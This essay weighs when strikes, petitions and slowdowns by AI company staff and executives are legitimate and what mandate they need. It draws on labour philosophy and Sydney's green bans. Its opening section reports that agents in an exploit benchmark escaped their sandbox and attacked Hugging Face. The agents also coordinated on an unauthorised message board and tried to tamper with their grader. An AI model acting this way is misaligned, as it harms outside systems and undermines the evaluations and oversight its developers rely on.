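# When collective stoppages by AI companies and their staff are legitimate, and what mandate they need

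## What collective action have AI companies and their staff taken?

A few companies build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through its research arm, Google DeepMind), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Since 2018, people who work at such companies have tried, with mixed results, to stop or slow work they thought harmful. The effort widened in 2026. Researchers resigned publicly, more than a thousand employees signed one letter, and in September several of the chief executives called for the whole industry to slow down.

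These actions range from those one person can take alone to those that need all the leading companies at once. Larger actions could halt more work, but they don't reliably attract more attention, since the most talked-about act of 2026 was one person's resignation.

### The Hugging Face incident

Much of what happened that autumn stems from a test that went wrong in July 2026. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) can exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. About 1,200 of them got out, according to the law firm Holland & Knight, and nearly all of those ran an internal research model. Hundreds attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents also exchanged more than 70,000 messages on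 an unauthorised message board and tried to tamper with the system grading them.

NDTV's *Resignations, Slowdown Calls* reports that neither company knew at first. OpenAI and Anthropic have since disclosed further attacks by their models on outside systems, most of which had happened months earlier without the companies' knowledge. Staff who already worried about losing control of a future system now had reason to worry about the systems their employers were running that summer.

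### Resignations

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and posted his reasons online. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". Others had left over safety before him. NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* lists Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma, who left a senior safety post at Anthropic earlier in 2026. Coxon's exit stood out because of how the people who stayed responded. "Jacob took the group chat public," one Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues, according to a New York Times report printed in The Irish Times. Several colleagues endorsed his concerns under their own names, and some AI workers began pressing their executives for a pause.

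Four days after Coxon quit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. According to Holland & Knight's summary, his reasons were the speed at which AI now helps to build better AI and the Hugging Face incident. Coxon's resignation may have affected the timing, but the order of events doesn't establish that it led Amodei to write the essay.

Sofia Liguori left Google DeepMind in October 2026 for a different reason: she objected to the company's military work. She had spent three years there applying machine learning to electricity grids. HR NEWS, a newsletter that pieced her story together from interviews, reports her view that talk of "rogue" models lets managers avoid responsibility for choices they are making now. Before resigning, she had helped to organise a demonstration outside the London office in February. In April, the day after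 Google announced a classified contract with the Pentagon, she staged what she called a personal sick-out, using sick leave and holiday to stop working.

In a sick-out, enough employees normally call in sick together to disrupt their employer. One person doing this has almost no effect on a company of Google's size, and Liguori later came to think the action was too small, saying "We should have gone on strike this year."

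Her resignation did have one concrete effect. She made public DeepMind's employment contract for researchers, which bars them for life from disparaging the company. According to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), the company is now looking to amend the clause.

### Petitions

A petition puts pressure on an employer without stopping work. How much pressure depends on how many people sign, their standing, and what the employer fears they might do next.

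Tech workers still cite the 2018 protest at Google over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed an open letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to pull the company out. According to Andrias in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*, they also asked pointed questions at company meetings and used an online group to plan protests. Google announced that it would not renew the contract.

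Later letters on military work have been less successful. Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* describes two from early 2026. In one, nearly 1,000 Google employees and over 100 from OpenAI opposed the Pentagon's use of their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. In the other, over 600 Google employees asked Pichai to refuse classified work altogether. Google then signed a deal that lets the Pentagon use its AI in classified settings for "any lawful use".

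In an interview with Smith in *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle*, JS Tan, a tech worker and organiser, said the method stopped working because tech executives lost patience. They sympathised at first and gave way, Tan said, but grew tired of staff telling them how to run their businesses and began to retaliate over letters and walkouts. Tan is a partisan in the dispute, and the explanation leaves out how much more the Pentagon's business may now be worth to these companies, but it fits what Google did to protesters in 2024.

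Petitions also vary in whom they address and what they are about. In May 2026, Meta staff started a petition against a programme that records their computer use to train AI models. It had over 1,600 signatures when Bansal (2026) wrote about it in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push*. Unlike the Maven letter, it was about the staff's own working conditions. In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

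Less formal criticism sometimes gets results where letters fail. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had openly attacked. Employees also told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company attributes its policy positions to what it sees in its own technology. Both explanations could be true, and outsiders have no good way to tell how much each contributed.

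### Walkouts and sit-ins

Workers take industrial action when they collectively refuse to do some or all of their work to pressure an employer. The mildest form is a walkout, in which workers leave their posts together, usually for a few hours.

The largest staff walkout in the industry took place at Google on 1 November 2018. About 20,000 employees and contractors around the world walked out, by the organisers' count, over how the company had handled sexual harassment claims against senior men. One of their demands was an end to the rule that sent such claims to private arbitration instead of the courts. Google dropped the rule for harassment and assault claims a week later.

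Six years later, the company took a much harder line. On 16 April 2024 Google workers occupied parts of its offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, to protest against Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. Google fired about 28 people that week. No Tech for Apartheid, the campaign behind the protest, puts the eventual total at about 50. Google said it fired them for physical disruption, because protesters had occupied work spaces and made colleagues feel unsafe. Some of the fired workers said many of those dismissed had not gone into the offices at all. The workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces labour law. HR NEWS found no public report of an outcome.

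It is hard to say what Google was reacting to, because the 2024 sit-ins differed from the 2018 walkout in several ways. Fewer people took part, they stayed in the building instead of leaving it, and they objected to one of Google's customers, whereas the walkout was over the treatment of staff.

### Strikes, so far only discussed

A strike is a longer and more costly refusal. AI researchers are interested in a narrow version, the research strike, in which staff would refuse work that improves a company's main AI models while other work continued, such as safety testing or keeping existing products running.

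Astral Codex Ten's November 2026 essay *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* describes a hypothetical refusal by staff. Suppose OpenAI's managers told researchers to build a "looped transformer", a type of model that is harder for people to monitor. A staff organisation could ask questions and then refuse. If managers answered that Anthropic would build it first, the organisers could ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike in the same circumstances. The essay concedes that such an arrangement might be legally borderline.

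No AI company's research staff appear to have struck, walked out or publicly pledged to strike in 2026. On 1 December, when DeepMind's London staff were about to vote on a union, Steinhorn quoted Liguori as saying that they had a lot of leverage but that she was not claiming a strike was close. Two related actions that autumn came from outside the companies' own staff. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, set for 20 October, was a call to the general public from a coalition of campaign groups. The workers in The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026) were guards employed by staffing agencies at the Californian offices of those and other technology companies. They voted to authorise a strike, which no researchers had done.

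The group closest to organising researchers for something similar is the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it on 10 September, two days after Coxon resigned. Its stated aims are to create "stronger safeguards" and to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin was appealing to people who were considering whether to resign too, and who might also ask what leverage they had if they stayed. By mid-November, according to an essay on Astral Codex Ten, the coalition was supporting interested employees and looking into other ways to organise. The essay also suggests demands that staff groups might make, including a deadline for bringing in independent evaluators and disclosure of how a company divides its computing power, but the coalition has not adopted these as its programme. Neither The Irish Times nor Astral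 Codex Ten gives a membership figure for the coalition.

The argument that a research strike would work rests on how hard top researchers are to replace. Curi notes that some have pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and Astral Codex Ten reasons that no company would lightly fire dozens of them at once. That reasoning applies to large groups. On 1 October OpenAI fired three employees, saying that they had mishandled sensitive information and broken the trust needed to keep its systems safe. Astral Codex Ten calls them safety researchers and says that the accusation now looks false. Whoever is right, scarcity did not protect these three employees, and no larger group has yet tested whether it would protect more people acting together.

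### When the companies themselves stop

Managers can halt work far more quickly than staff can. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing well. According to Holland & Knight, it also slowed its wider development and stopped work on its next model, Astra. None of this required employees to refuse work. The pause was short, however, and OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September while admitting that it was finding its models harder to understand and monitor.

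In September, the executives proposed a joint slowdown because a company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to pull ahead. In his essay, Amodei called for "pacing", deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk agreed the same day, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the idea. Altman had already told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg objected that each company should set its own pace, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, rejected the idea of a pause.

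This was support for a call to slow down, well short of an agreement to do so. Beyond that call, the only specific measure NDTV reports the executives supporting is giving outside firms access to check their systems, which a company can do without slowing down. After the essay appeared, Holland & Knight treated as open questions whether the companies would act and how they would deal with competition law if they did.

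### Legality, legitimacy, wisdom and success

People who argue about such actions often confuse four judgements: whether an action was legal, successful, wise or legitimate. In the case of Project Maven, someone could think the employees' letter legitimate and still think it foolish. Employees may legally write to their chief executive, though whether the law protects them from dismissal for doing so is a separate question. Whether the letter succeeded depends on the aim. Google gave up the contract, as the signers asked, but Palantir, a defence software company, took over the work and the programme continued. Whether the letter was wise depends on what people could know at the time. A critic might say that Google's engineers gave up their influence over a system that was coming anyway, and a defender might reply that nobody has to do a harmful thing merely because someone else will. An action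 is legitimate if others have reason to accept it, or at least not to obstruct it. Here that depends on whether Google's managers, the employees who had not signed, and a Pentagon that answers to an elected government had reason to accept that a few thousand staff should influence the decision.

The legitimacy of these actions depends largely on whether the people who take them have a mandate, which is authority that the members of a group give someone to act or speak for them on a stated matter. Coxon did not need a mandate to leave his own job. The security guards' vote gave their union a mandate for a strike against particular employers. The signatures on the Maven letter gave its organisers no authority to speak for the many colleagues who had not signed. Amodei's position lets him direct work at Anthropic but not at OpenAI.

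## What makes a collective refusal to work legitimate?

A strike burdens people who had no vote on it, such as the employer and its customers, so even a unanimous vote isn't enough to make it legitimate. Strikers need a justification that these outsiders have some reason to accept. The philosophical literature on this is small, and much of it starts from an oddity in what strikers claim.

### Refusing the work but keeping the job

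When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he gave up his salary and the company was free to replace him. A striker also stops working, but expects to return to the job. McLeod and Tanyi report in *Liberalism and the Right to Strike* that philosophers commonly see strikers as refusing to do a job while keeping a claim to it. An employer might compare the striker to a tenant who stops paying rent and insists on keeping the flat.

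In *Quitting Work but Not the Job* (2016), the political theorist Alex Gourevitch observes that governments almost everywhere recognise a right to strike, yet the right sounds like a privilege that a liberal society shouldn't grant. A full justification has to explain both why workers may refuse together and why the employer should keep their jobs open. Most arguments justify the refusal better than they justify the claim to the job.

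### Freedom of contract and association

The simplest defence relies on freedoms that nearly everyone accepts. People may decline to work for someone else, and they may join together and coordinate what they do. So if each of a hundred researchers may stop work, all hundred may agree to stop on the same morning. Even Friedrich Hayek, while attacking union power in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), accepts that workers have a right to withhold their labour together. He adds that people in some jobs should have to sign this right away.

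One person's right to refuse work may not extend to a group, because a researcher who stays home has little effect on a company, while a hundred could halt a training run. Even if workers may refuse together, it doesn't follow that they have a right to keep their jobs. Reiff notes in *In the Name of Liberty* (2020) that freedom of association lets workers form a body but doesn't give that body a right to do anything, including strike. Freedom of contract arguably helps the employer more than the workers, since a company that may choose whom to hire may also hire replacements.

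*The Right to Strike and Contestatory Citizenship* tries to repair the argument by basing the right to strike on three liberties together: freedom from forced labour, freedom of association and freedom of expression. Freedom of expression supports the strikers' claim to keep their jobs, because if a strike is partly a way of contesting a decision, sacking them begins to look like a penalty for dissent.

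Strikers may also be breaking a contract they signed freely. McLeod and Tanyi reply that no employment contract covers everything, and that strikes often begin because the employer has tried to change the terms without the workers' agreement. By the same reasoning, a researcher who joined an AI company because of its published safety commitments, and then saw managers drop them, could say that the company had changed the terms first.

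### Bargaining power

A different argument starts from the unequal bargaining power of the two sides. A large employer can easily do without one worker, but a worker who loses the job may not be able to pay the rent, so the terms they agree on will reflect the worker's need as well as the value of the work. If workers can stop together, the employer also has something to lose, and the bargain becomes fairer. This argument does explain why strikers have a claim to their jobs, because workers who could lose their jobs by striking would be back in the weak position the strike was meant to correct.

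Hayek thought that whatever truth this argument once held, it no longer applied by 1960. He argued that bargaining power had shifted towards workers because employers had invested so much in specialised plant and cars had made workers so mobile. His reply fits AI researchers fairly well, since their employers have spent vast sums on data centres and a leading researcher can move to a competitor. Few people would accept that such a researcher needs to strike to get a fair salary.

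Being able to negotiate higher pay doesn't give staff control over how their work is used, though. Even if Google's engineers could easily find other jobs, their 2026 letter against classified military work didn't stop the contract.

### Resistance to oppression

Gourevitch's own answer to the puzzle runs as follows:

1. Most people own too little to live without a wage, so they have to work for someone. Changing employers doesn't alter that. He calls this structural domination.
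2. At work, managers hold wide authority over what people do, and workers have to submit to it. This is personal domination.
3. People may resist domination by acting together.
4. A strike resists it by reversing, for a while, who has power over whom.

Because workers depend on wages, they have a claim to keep their jobs while they refuse to work. Resigning would only free dissatisfied workers to find another boss, since they would still need to work.

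Gourevitch (2018), in *The Right to Strike*, goes further and defends some illegal tactics. Low-paid workers are easy to replace, so they often can't win unless they block the entrance or occupy the building. Doing so violates the employer's property rights and the replacements' freedom to take the work. He argues that the right to strike has priority because those same economic liberties help produce the oppression the strikers are resisting.

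*The Only Effective Strike Is a Disruptive Strike* (2023), an article in the British magazine Tribune, makes this argument for a general audience. It ends by presenting a choice between allowing workers to use disruptive and unlawful tactics and allowing the state to suppress them violently. But someone could oppose both mass pickets and sending in the police, and prefer to change the law so that low-paid workers don't need pickets to win. The article also sets aside harm to third parties as a separate problem, though that problem is central to a stoppage over AI.

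Reiff bases his case for unions on liberty, a premise that more of their opponents share. Defenders of unions usually point to good effects, such as higher wages, and critics answer that these can't justify infringing liberty. Reiff's argument appeals in part to republican liberty, which is freedom from the arbitrary will of another person. A firm threatens that freedom because its managers can direct people who have little say in return. Unions check this threat, so he concludes that a just capitalist society must provide one in every workplace, whether or not the staff have organised it themselves.

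His argument is useful here because it doesn't require workers to be poor. It supports a standing organisation more directly than it supports any particular strike. The powers he sets out to defend in his introduction include collective bargaining, representing members in disputes and lobbying, but not striking. He leaves much of the detail to voters.

### Hayek's objection

Hayek's main concern about strikes was the harm to other workers, although people often think it was the harm to employers. He argued that a union can raise real wages above the market level only by limiting the supply of labour. Some workers get the higher wage, but those the union keeps out end up in worse jobs or none. The excluded workers have no reason to cooperate, so the union has to force them, with massed pickets or with agreements that reserve jobs for members, and its power over the employer comes from this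 power over fellow workers.

Hayek argued that unions also harm the public by causing inflation and by keeping industries from growing where unions are strong. He thought it would be dangerous for a government to control the direction of the economy, and intolerable for one group to do so.

Gourevitch accepts that many effective strikes are coercive and defends them anyway. The political theorist Peter Levine instead argues that people have a right to create and govern groups, and that governments and companies can also keep a person out of a particular job. The comparison weakens the charge that unions do something unique. Hayek could still answer that picketers, unlike companies, turn people away from premises they don't own.

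McLeod and Tanyi say that strikers may foresee harm to the public without intending it, and that a strike that puts nobody at risk of death or injury may be more an inconvenience than a harm. The point about intention is weak, because strikes often work by causing disruption. A rail strike that delayed no passengers would put little pressure on the railway. Prindle Institute's *The Right to Strike* makes the better argument that strikers and the public sometimes want the same thing, as when nurses strike over understaffing that also endangers patients. The article concedes that there is little long-term research on whether the public gains overall.

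Much of Hayek's objection doesn't apply to a research strike. People who stop work to demand a safety check aren't raising their wages by keeping others out, and they aren't coercing colleagues as long as those who disagree can keep working. But his hostility to workers' control does apply. He argued that a company can't be run for a fixed body of workers and for its consumers at the same time, and a staff veto over AI training would give a few hundred people a decision that affects everyone. A few executives make that decision now, and the public didn't elect them either. That puts the staff in no worse a position than the executives, but it doesn't give the staff a right to decide.

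### Do these arguments work for AI researchers?

The workers who can strike effectively without coercion are often not those with the strongest reason to strike. In Boston Review, Gourevitch describes nearly 40,000 technicians at Verizon, an American telephone company, who won a favourable contract after a seven-week strike. They were so hard to replace that they only had to stop working. He thinks warehouse and fast-food workers have a stronger claim but usually can't win without coercion.

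Even more than the Verizon technicians, AI researchers could strike effectively without blocking entrances, and they can hardly plead need. In the Tribune version of the argument, people wealthy enough to avoid the labour market are not forced to work, even if they do. A top AI researcher belongs in that group. Owning shares in the company weakens the oppression argument further, because it makes the researcher a part-owner who profits from the work. (Shares also make the protest more credible, because strikers who delay a model may be reducing the value of their own holdings.) The oppression argument applies much better to the security guards who voted to strike that autumn.

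Some of Gourevitch's objections apply to well-paid workers too. Tribune lists powers that workers give managers by signing a contract, and Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on disparaging the company is one of these. Money lets a researcher leave but doesn't give them a say in what the company builds.

The arguments that best withstand objections don't depend on pay. The argument from conscience is that nobody should have to do work they sincerely believe is gravely wrong. Another argument is based on complicity. A researcher who helps train a model that then attacks other companies' systems, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, has contributed to the harm in a way that a bystander hasn't. An employer may answer that each contribution is tiny and that someone else would have made it, but the second point is a poor excuse in most other settings.

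Conscience and complicity both justify refusing, but they don't show why the researcher should keep the job, since resigning or moving to another team would satisfy both. To show that, the strikers need an argument about voice. McLeod and Tanyi treat a strike as a form of moral protest, and so as an exercise of the sense of justice, one of two capacities that the philosopher John Rawls thought basic liberties should protect. If objectors must leave to object, the company loses the people who were most worried about the work.

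The right to a voice supports a stoppage that aims to get an explanation, a hearing or an outside check. It gives much less support to one that aims to put the staff in charge of the company's research, because a right to be heard does not entitle them to get their way.

### Stopping work for other people: the green bans

If a strike over AI safety did any good, most of those who benefited would be outsiders. Workers have acted for public causes before. *There is no such thing as an illegal strike*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal Forum, describes Minneapolis bus drivers who protested on the job over police violence against Black people. In the fullest example, building workers in 1970s Sydney refused to build.

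The New South Wales Builders Labourers' Federation had about 11,000 members, and its first ban concerned Kelly's Bush, bushland in the harbour suburb of Hunters Hill where the developer A.V. Jennings planned luxury houses. According to the National Museum of Australia's *First green bans*, local women formed a committee in September 1970 and lobbied the council and the state government without success. In 1971 the responsible minister rezoned the land for housing. The women then went to the union, which wouldn't act without evidence of local support. More than 600 people came to a public meeting, and the union imposed its ban on 17 June 1971.

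Jennings said it would use non-union labour. According to a history published by the IWW, a radical union, workers on a Jennings office block in North Sydney replied that if the company touched one tree, "this half-completed building will remain so forever". Jennings had to sell the land to the council, and it is still a public reserve.

No builders' labourers lived in Hunters Hill, as Overland's *Can the past be salvaged* (2020) points out, and some members asked why the place should concern them. Jack Mundey, the union's secretary, answered that higher wages were of little use in cities "devoid of parks and denuded of trees". As a claim about the members' own interests, this is weak, since few of them were likely to spend time in Hunters Hill. The union had a better argument in what it called the social responsibility of labour, which Reason in Revolt's *Green Bans* sums up as the principle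 that workers should withdraw their labour from harmful projects. This is the complicity argument again, and it doesn't depend on who benefits from the refusal.

Critics could fairly reply that an elected government had approved the houses. The public meeting showed that the ban had support beyond one union official, but the people who came were mostly neighbours, and nobody held a meeting for those who might have lived in the new houses.

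That problem is plainer in some of the 54 bans listed in Commons Library's *Green Bans Timeline*, where those who lost out weren't property companies. In Woollahra, the union stopped the Royal Blind Society from demolishing a house it owned and wanted to redevelop for income. In Waterloo, the union blocked public housing towers at the request of a residents' group, which had drawn up its own plan for low-cost homes.

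In the union's favour, it lifted bans when the facts changed. It dropped one on the oldest house in Bathurst after an inspection with the National Trust, the council and the developers found the building in poor condition. It ended the ban in the Rocks, a historic district of Sydney, once planners had taken the high-rise blocks out of the scheme. Builders can put up a delayed building later but can't bring back a demolished street, which is a strong argument for letting a small group halt a project temporarily, but a weak one for letting it do so permanently.

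Other bans had nothing to do with what the labourers were building. Members voted to build no new homes for doctors in the state until doctors cooperated with the national government's plan for universal health care. Building a doctor's house does no harm, so avoiding complicity can't justify this refusal. The labourers were using their leverage, as they were when they threatened to abandon the office block in North Sydney. AI staff would face the same choice. They could refuse only the training work that they think dangerous, or they could stop all work, which would hurt the company more but would need a separate justification.

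The labourers had that leverage because Sydney was booming. Hogg estimates in *Green Bans Forever* that they prevented about $3 billion worth of development. He also finds that the press consistently opposed the bans, though people later called their leaders heroes. This later approval suggests that many of the bans were wise, but it can't show whether the union was entitled to impose them at the time. The union's federal branch ended the bans when it took over the New South Wales branch in 1974–75.

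### Four tests, and why people dispute them

A strike burdens people who didn't agree to it. They can reasonably ask whether the cause is serious, whether the harm is proportionate to the aim, whether the strikers tried milder means first, and whether the employer could end the strike by giving way. People ask similar questions about wars and civil disobedience.

Suppose researchers at one company refuse to work on a training run until outside evaluators have checked whether the model can escape its test environment. Other staff keep existing products and safety testing running.

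Strikers can show that their cause is serious more easily than they could before July 2026, because they can point to the attack on Hugging Face and needn't predict human extinction. The dispute is over how likely something much worse is, and who should judge. Reiff points out that when people reasonably disagree about the probabilities, they can't decide what to do by arguing from consequences, but they still can by arguing from rights. "We won't help to build this unchecked" is therefore a stronger argument than a percentage chance of catastrophe. However, it justifies only the researchers' own refusal, and they still have to show why the company should meet their demand.

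A short delay for an outside check looks proportionate, especially as safety work continues. Doctors who strike face a much harder version of this test, since patients may die. But the result depends heavily on what people count. If a striker multiplies a tiny chance of extinction by the number of people alive, almost any disruption will seem proportionate. An employer can likewise make almost any stoppage seem disproportionate by counting every future benefit of the model as a harm of delay. A more sensible question is how much risk this particular stoppage would remove. It may remove little if a rival will train a similar model next month without any check.

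Whether the researchers have tried everything else depends on what they have asked for and whom they have asked. The Kelly's Bush committee had lobbied both levels of government and lost before it turned to the union. AI staff have written many letters, but the largest one on safety in 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, was addressed to the US government. Strikers would still need to put their specific demand to their own managers and give them time to answer. A workable last-resort rule would require strikers to try only the milder means that have a realistic chance of working in time. Taken literally, a last-resort rule would forbid every strike, because strikers could always write another letter and a company could keep consulting until the training run had finished. Those who follow Gourevitch would also ask why people resisting oppression must exhaust milder means first.

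The demand also has to be one that the employer can meet, or the strike becomes a punishment the employer can't end. In one of the green bans, the labourers stopped work on a building at Sydney University because its professors had blocked a course on feminist philosophy. The university could allow the course, and when it did, the union lifted the ban. But the doctors who wanted houses could not meet the union's demand, because no single doctor could make the whole profession cooperate.

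By this standard, strikers can fairly demand outside evaluation before a training run, but not an end to all frontier AI development, because no one company can deliver that. Some people reject the test because it would rule out strikes aimed at governments, which many unions consider legitimate whether or not they are legal. Companies also have an interest in exaggerating what they can't do. Strikers can avoid part of the difficulty by asking the company to commit to pausing if named rivals do the same. OpenAI's staff could start by asking Sam Altman to put his own offer of this kind in writing.

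## Whose consent does a collective action need?

Organisers can have a serious cause and a modest demand and still have no right to act for the people they involve. A manager who receives a letter from "the staff" can fairly ask how many of the staff have read it. The argument for requiring a mandate runs as follows:

1. A collective action uses a group's name, which belongs to all the members.
2. It binds colleagues who may disagree, or at least burdens them.
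3. It imposes costs on people outside the group.
4. Nobody may do these things to other people without authority.
5. Only the members' consent can supply that authority.

So organisers need the members' consent before they act.

Speaking in the name of "the staff" takes authority, because a false claim about what they think misrepresents them. Binding colleagues also takes authority, but merely burdening them doesn't. An engineer who resigns leaves colleagues with extra work, and nobody thinks they should have had a vote on it. As with any strike, even a unanimous vote doesn't give a stoppage the consent of the outsiders it burdens.

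The argument also conflates four acts: stopping one's own work alongside others, speaking for a group, binding members who disagree, and halting something the public uses. People who only stop work alongside others need no mandate, because each decides only about their own labour. The extra harm a group can do affects whether a stoppage is proportionate, but participants still don't need permission from colleagues who keep working. The other three acts intrude more on other people, so they need more authority.

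### 120 people out of 1,000

Suppose an AI company has 1,000 staff, and 120 of them stop work until outside evaluators have checked a new model.

If 120 of a company's 1,000 employees stop work and announce themselves as "120 employees", the organisers need only the consent of each of those 120. The other 880 can keep working and say that they disagree.

Suppose 120 of a company's 1,000 staff stop work to demand an outside check on a new model. Without asking their colleagues, they announce that "the staff" have stopped work. This overstates their support and misrepresents colleagues who disagree, since a researcher who supports the new model now appears to oppose it. The organisers could fix this by asking everyone. If 600 back the demand, the organisers can say that most staff want an outside check and that 120 have stopped work to get one. But a mandate covers only the question people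 answered, so the 600 still haven't agreed to stop work themselves or to any further demand, such as an end to military contracts.

If the organisers tell all 1,000 to stay away and threaten to penalise anyone who comes in, even the support of 600 isn't enough, because outvoting the other 400 doesn't show that they agreed to be bound by the vote. They need to have accepted the procedure beforehand, for instance by joining a union whose rules let a ballot commit its members.

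In the last case, the group is only eight engineers, who keep the training cluster running. If they stay at home, training stops for everyone. Their action has far more effect than that of the 120, even though they don't act in anyone else's name or give anyone orders. They may still refuse to work, since being hard to replace doesn't oblige anyone to stay. If they hand over their notes and passwords, they withdraw only their own labour, because the company can find other people to do the job. But if they keep the passwords, they are deciding for the other 992, who never gave them that power.

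The eight would face a harder question if their absence also took down a tool that customers rely on, because customers would lose something they already use rather than wait longer for a new model. Staff cannot consent to that loss on customers' behalf, even by a vote. The engineers would have to justify the outage to customers directly, and at least give them notice and keep the most essential services running.

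### Speaking for people who didn't elect you

Political theorists have mostly studied representation with parliaments in mind. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), Hanna Pitkin discusses two ways of tying representatives to the people they represent: authorisation, in which people give someone the right to act for them beforehand, and accountability, in which the representative has to answer to them afterwards and can lose the position. Elections provide both at once, as Montanaro (2008) notes in *Self-Authorized Representatives*, using the example of senators.

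A workplace representative can easily be authorised without being accountable, or the reverse. A meeting might elect a spokesperson who never reports back, while an unelected volunteer might circulate every draft, pass on objections and step down when colleagues ask. Pitkin thought that neither authorisation nor accountability settles what representatives should do once they have the role. In her view, they must also act in the interests of the people they represent and respond to their wishes. On that view, the volunteer may well represent colleagues better than the elected spokesperson, though managers would have more trouble recognising the volunteer as a representative.

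In *Who Elected Oxfam?*, Laura Montanaro writes mainly about organisations that appoint themselves to represent others, such as Oxfam, a charity that presses governments for fairer trade rules on behalf of the world's poor. Montanaro asks how to tell which of several conflicting spokespeople is legitimate when none was elected. Many people assume that those close to a community can represent it well because they can talk to its members and answer to them. By that measure, an AI researcher is better placed than an outside campaigner to say what AI researchers think.

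Closeness to colleagues is weak evidence that someone speaks for them, though, since people who work closely together can disagree completely. Montanaro argues for a better test in *Self-Appointed Representation and Self-Determination*: when someone claims to speak for people, those people get an opportunity to accept or reject the claim. Several Anthropic employees accepted Jacob Coxon's claim when they endorsed his concerns under their own names. But the test works only if people can also reject a claim safely. Staff who say nothing may agree, disagree or fear for their jobs, so organisers need a way to count support without exposing supporters.

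Salkin (2024), in *Speaking for Others*, defines an informal political representative as someone whom an audience treats as speaking or acting for others on a public matter, although no election or other regular procedure chose them. If a neighbour makes a personal complaint at a council meeting and the councillors take it as the view of the whole street, the neighbour becomes the street's representative, perhaps without knowing it. Coxon resigned on his own behalf, but anyone who read his post as the view of Anthropic's researchers made him their informal representative. He could hardly have prevented that, though someone in his position can at least say whom they are not speaking for.

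Salkin thinks such representatives do a lot of good, because they can voice interests that elected politicians neglect and show scattered people that they share a problem. But the people they speak for did not elect them and can't vote them out. In 1895 Booker T. Washington, a Black educator, promised white southerners the "patient, sympathetic help" of his race. He was speaking for millions of people who had not chosen him to make that promise. An organiser who assured a company that its staff would return to work as soon as evaluators arrived would be doing the same on a small scale, and would be binding colleagues as well as speaking for them.

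Representatives can also favour one part of a group over another. Salkin cites the historian Barbara Ransby's criticism of the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, a civil rights organisation. Its founders cared most about voting and equal treatment in public places, while many Black southerners were sharecroppers who could barely afford a bus fare. A committee of researchers that spoke for "AI workers" could similarly overlook the security guards, whose complaints are mostly different. The guards can send their own representatives, because a group can have any number of informal ones.

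### When a minority may act alone

If staff could act only with a majority behind them, a few people with good reason to be alarmed would have to keep doing the work until they had persuaded most of their colleagues. The team that tests a model may see something that its colleagues won't hear about for weeks, and confidentiality rules may stop it from telling them. A majority may also reject a justified stoppage for bad reasons. Employees who own shares may vote against it because a late model could lose them money, and others may do so because they expect managers to find out how they voted.

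These are good reasons to let a minority refuse its own work and explain why, but they don't entitle it to use the group's name or control what colleagues do. Any greater power given to one minority would also be available to a minority with the opposite view. If 120 employees refused to do safety testing because they believed it delays medical discoveries, most supporters of a research strike would accept their right to refuse, but would be appalled if they could stop everyone else from testing.

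*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives a statistical reason for caution too. The curse arises when each of several people can take a step that affects everyone, whatever the others think. All of them want what is best, but each may misjudge it. The step goes ahead if even one person thinks it is a good idea, so the most optimistic person decides, and the group acts too often.

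Suppose five companies could each release a kind of model that would be harmful to release, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that release is a good idea. The chance that all five decide correctly is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one releases the model. For *N* companies, each with a probability *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. At the same 10% error rate, that is 65% for ten companies and 88% for twenty. If the five companies instead took a majority vote and followed the result, they would wrongly choose release less than 1% of the time, because at least three would have to make the same mistake.

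These figures assume that the companies make their mistakes independently. But the companies read the same research and hire from one another, so they will tend to make the same mistakes. The 41% is therefore too high, and majorities are less reliable than the calculation suggests.

The same arithmetic can count against stopping. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the problem also arises when any one member of a group can block something that needs them all, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto. Suppose a training run is worth doing, five teams are essential to it, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is too dangerous. There is then a 41% chance that at least one of them halts a worthwhile project. The eight engineers are in this position, so they should want stronger evidence than they would need if the decision were theirs alone, because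 the team that stops the run is likely to be the one that has overestimated the danger most.

The curse is a reason for caution about whichever outcome a single actor can bring about alone. If one company mistakenly decides to pause and four rivals carry on, that company loses its lead, but the world still gets the technology. If one company releases a dangerous model, the restraint of the other four achieves very little. The curse is therefore mainly a reason for competing companies not to release, but for teams that can each halt a project, it is a reason not to stop. It hardly applies to the 120 employees if the company can carry on without them.

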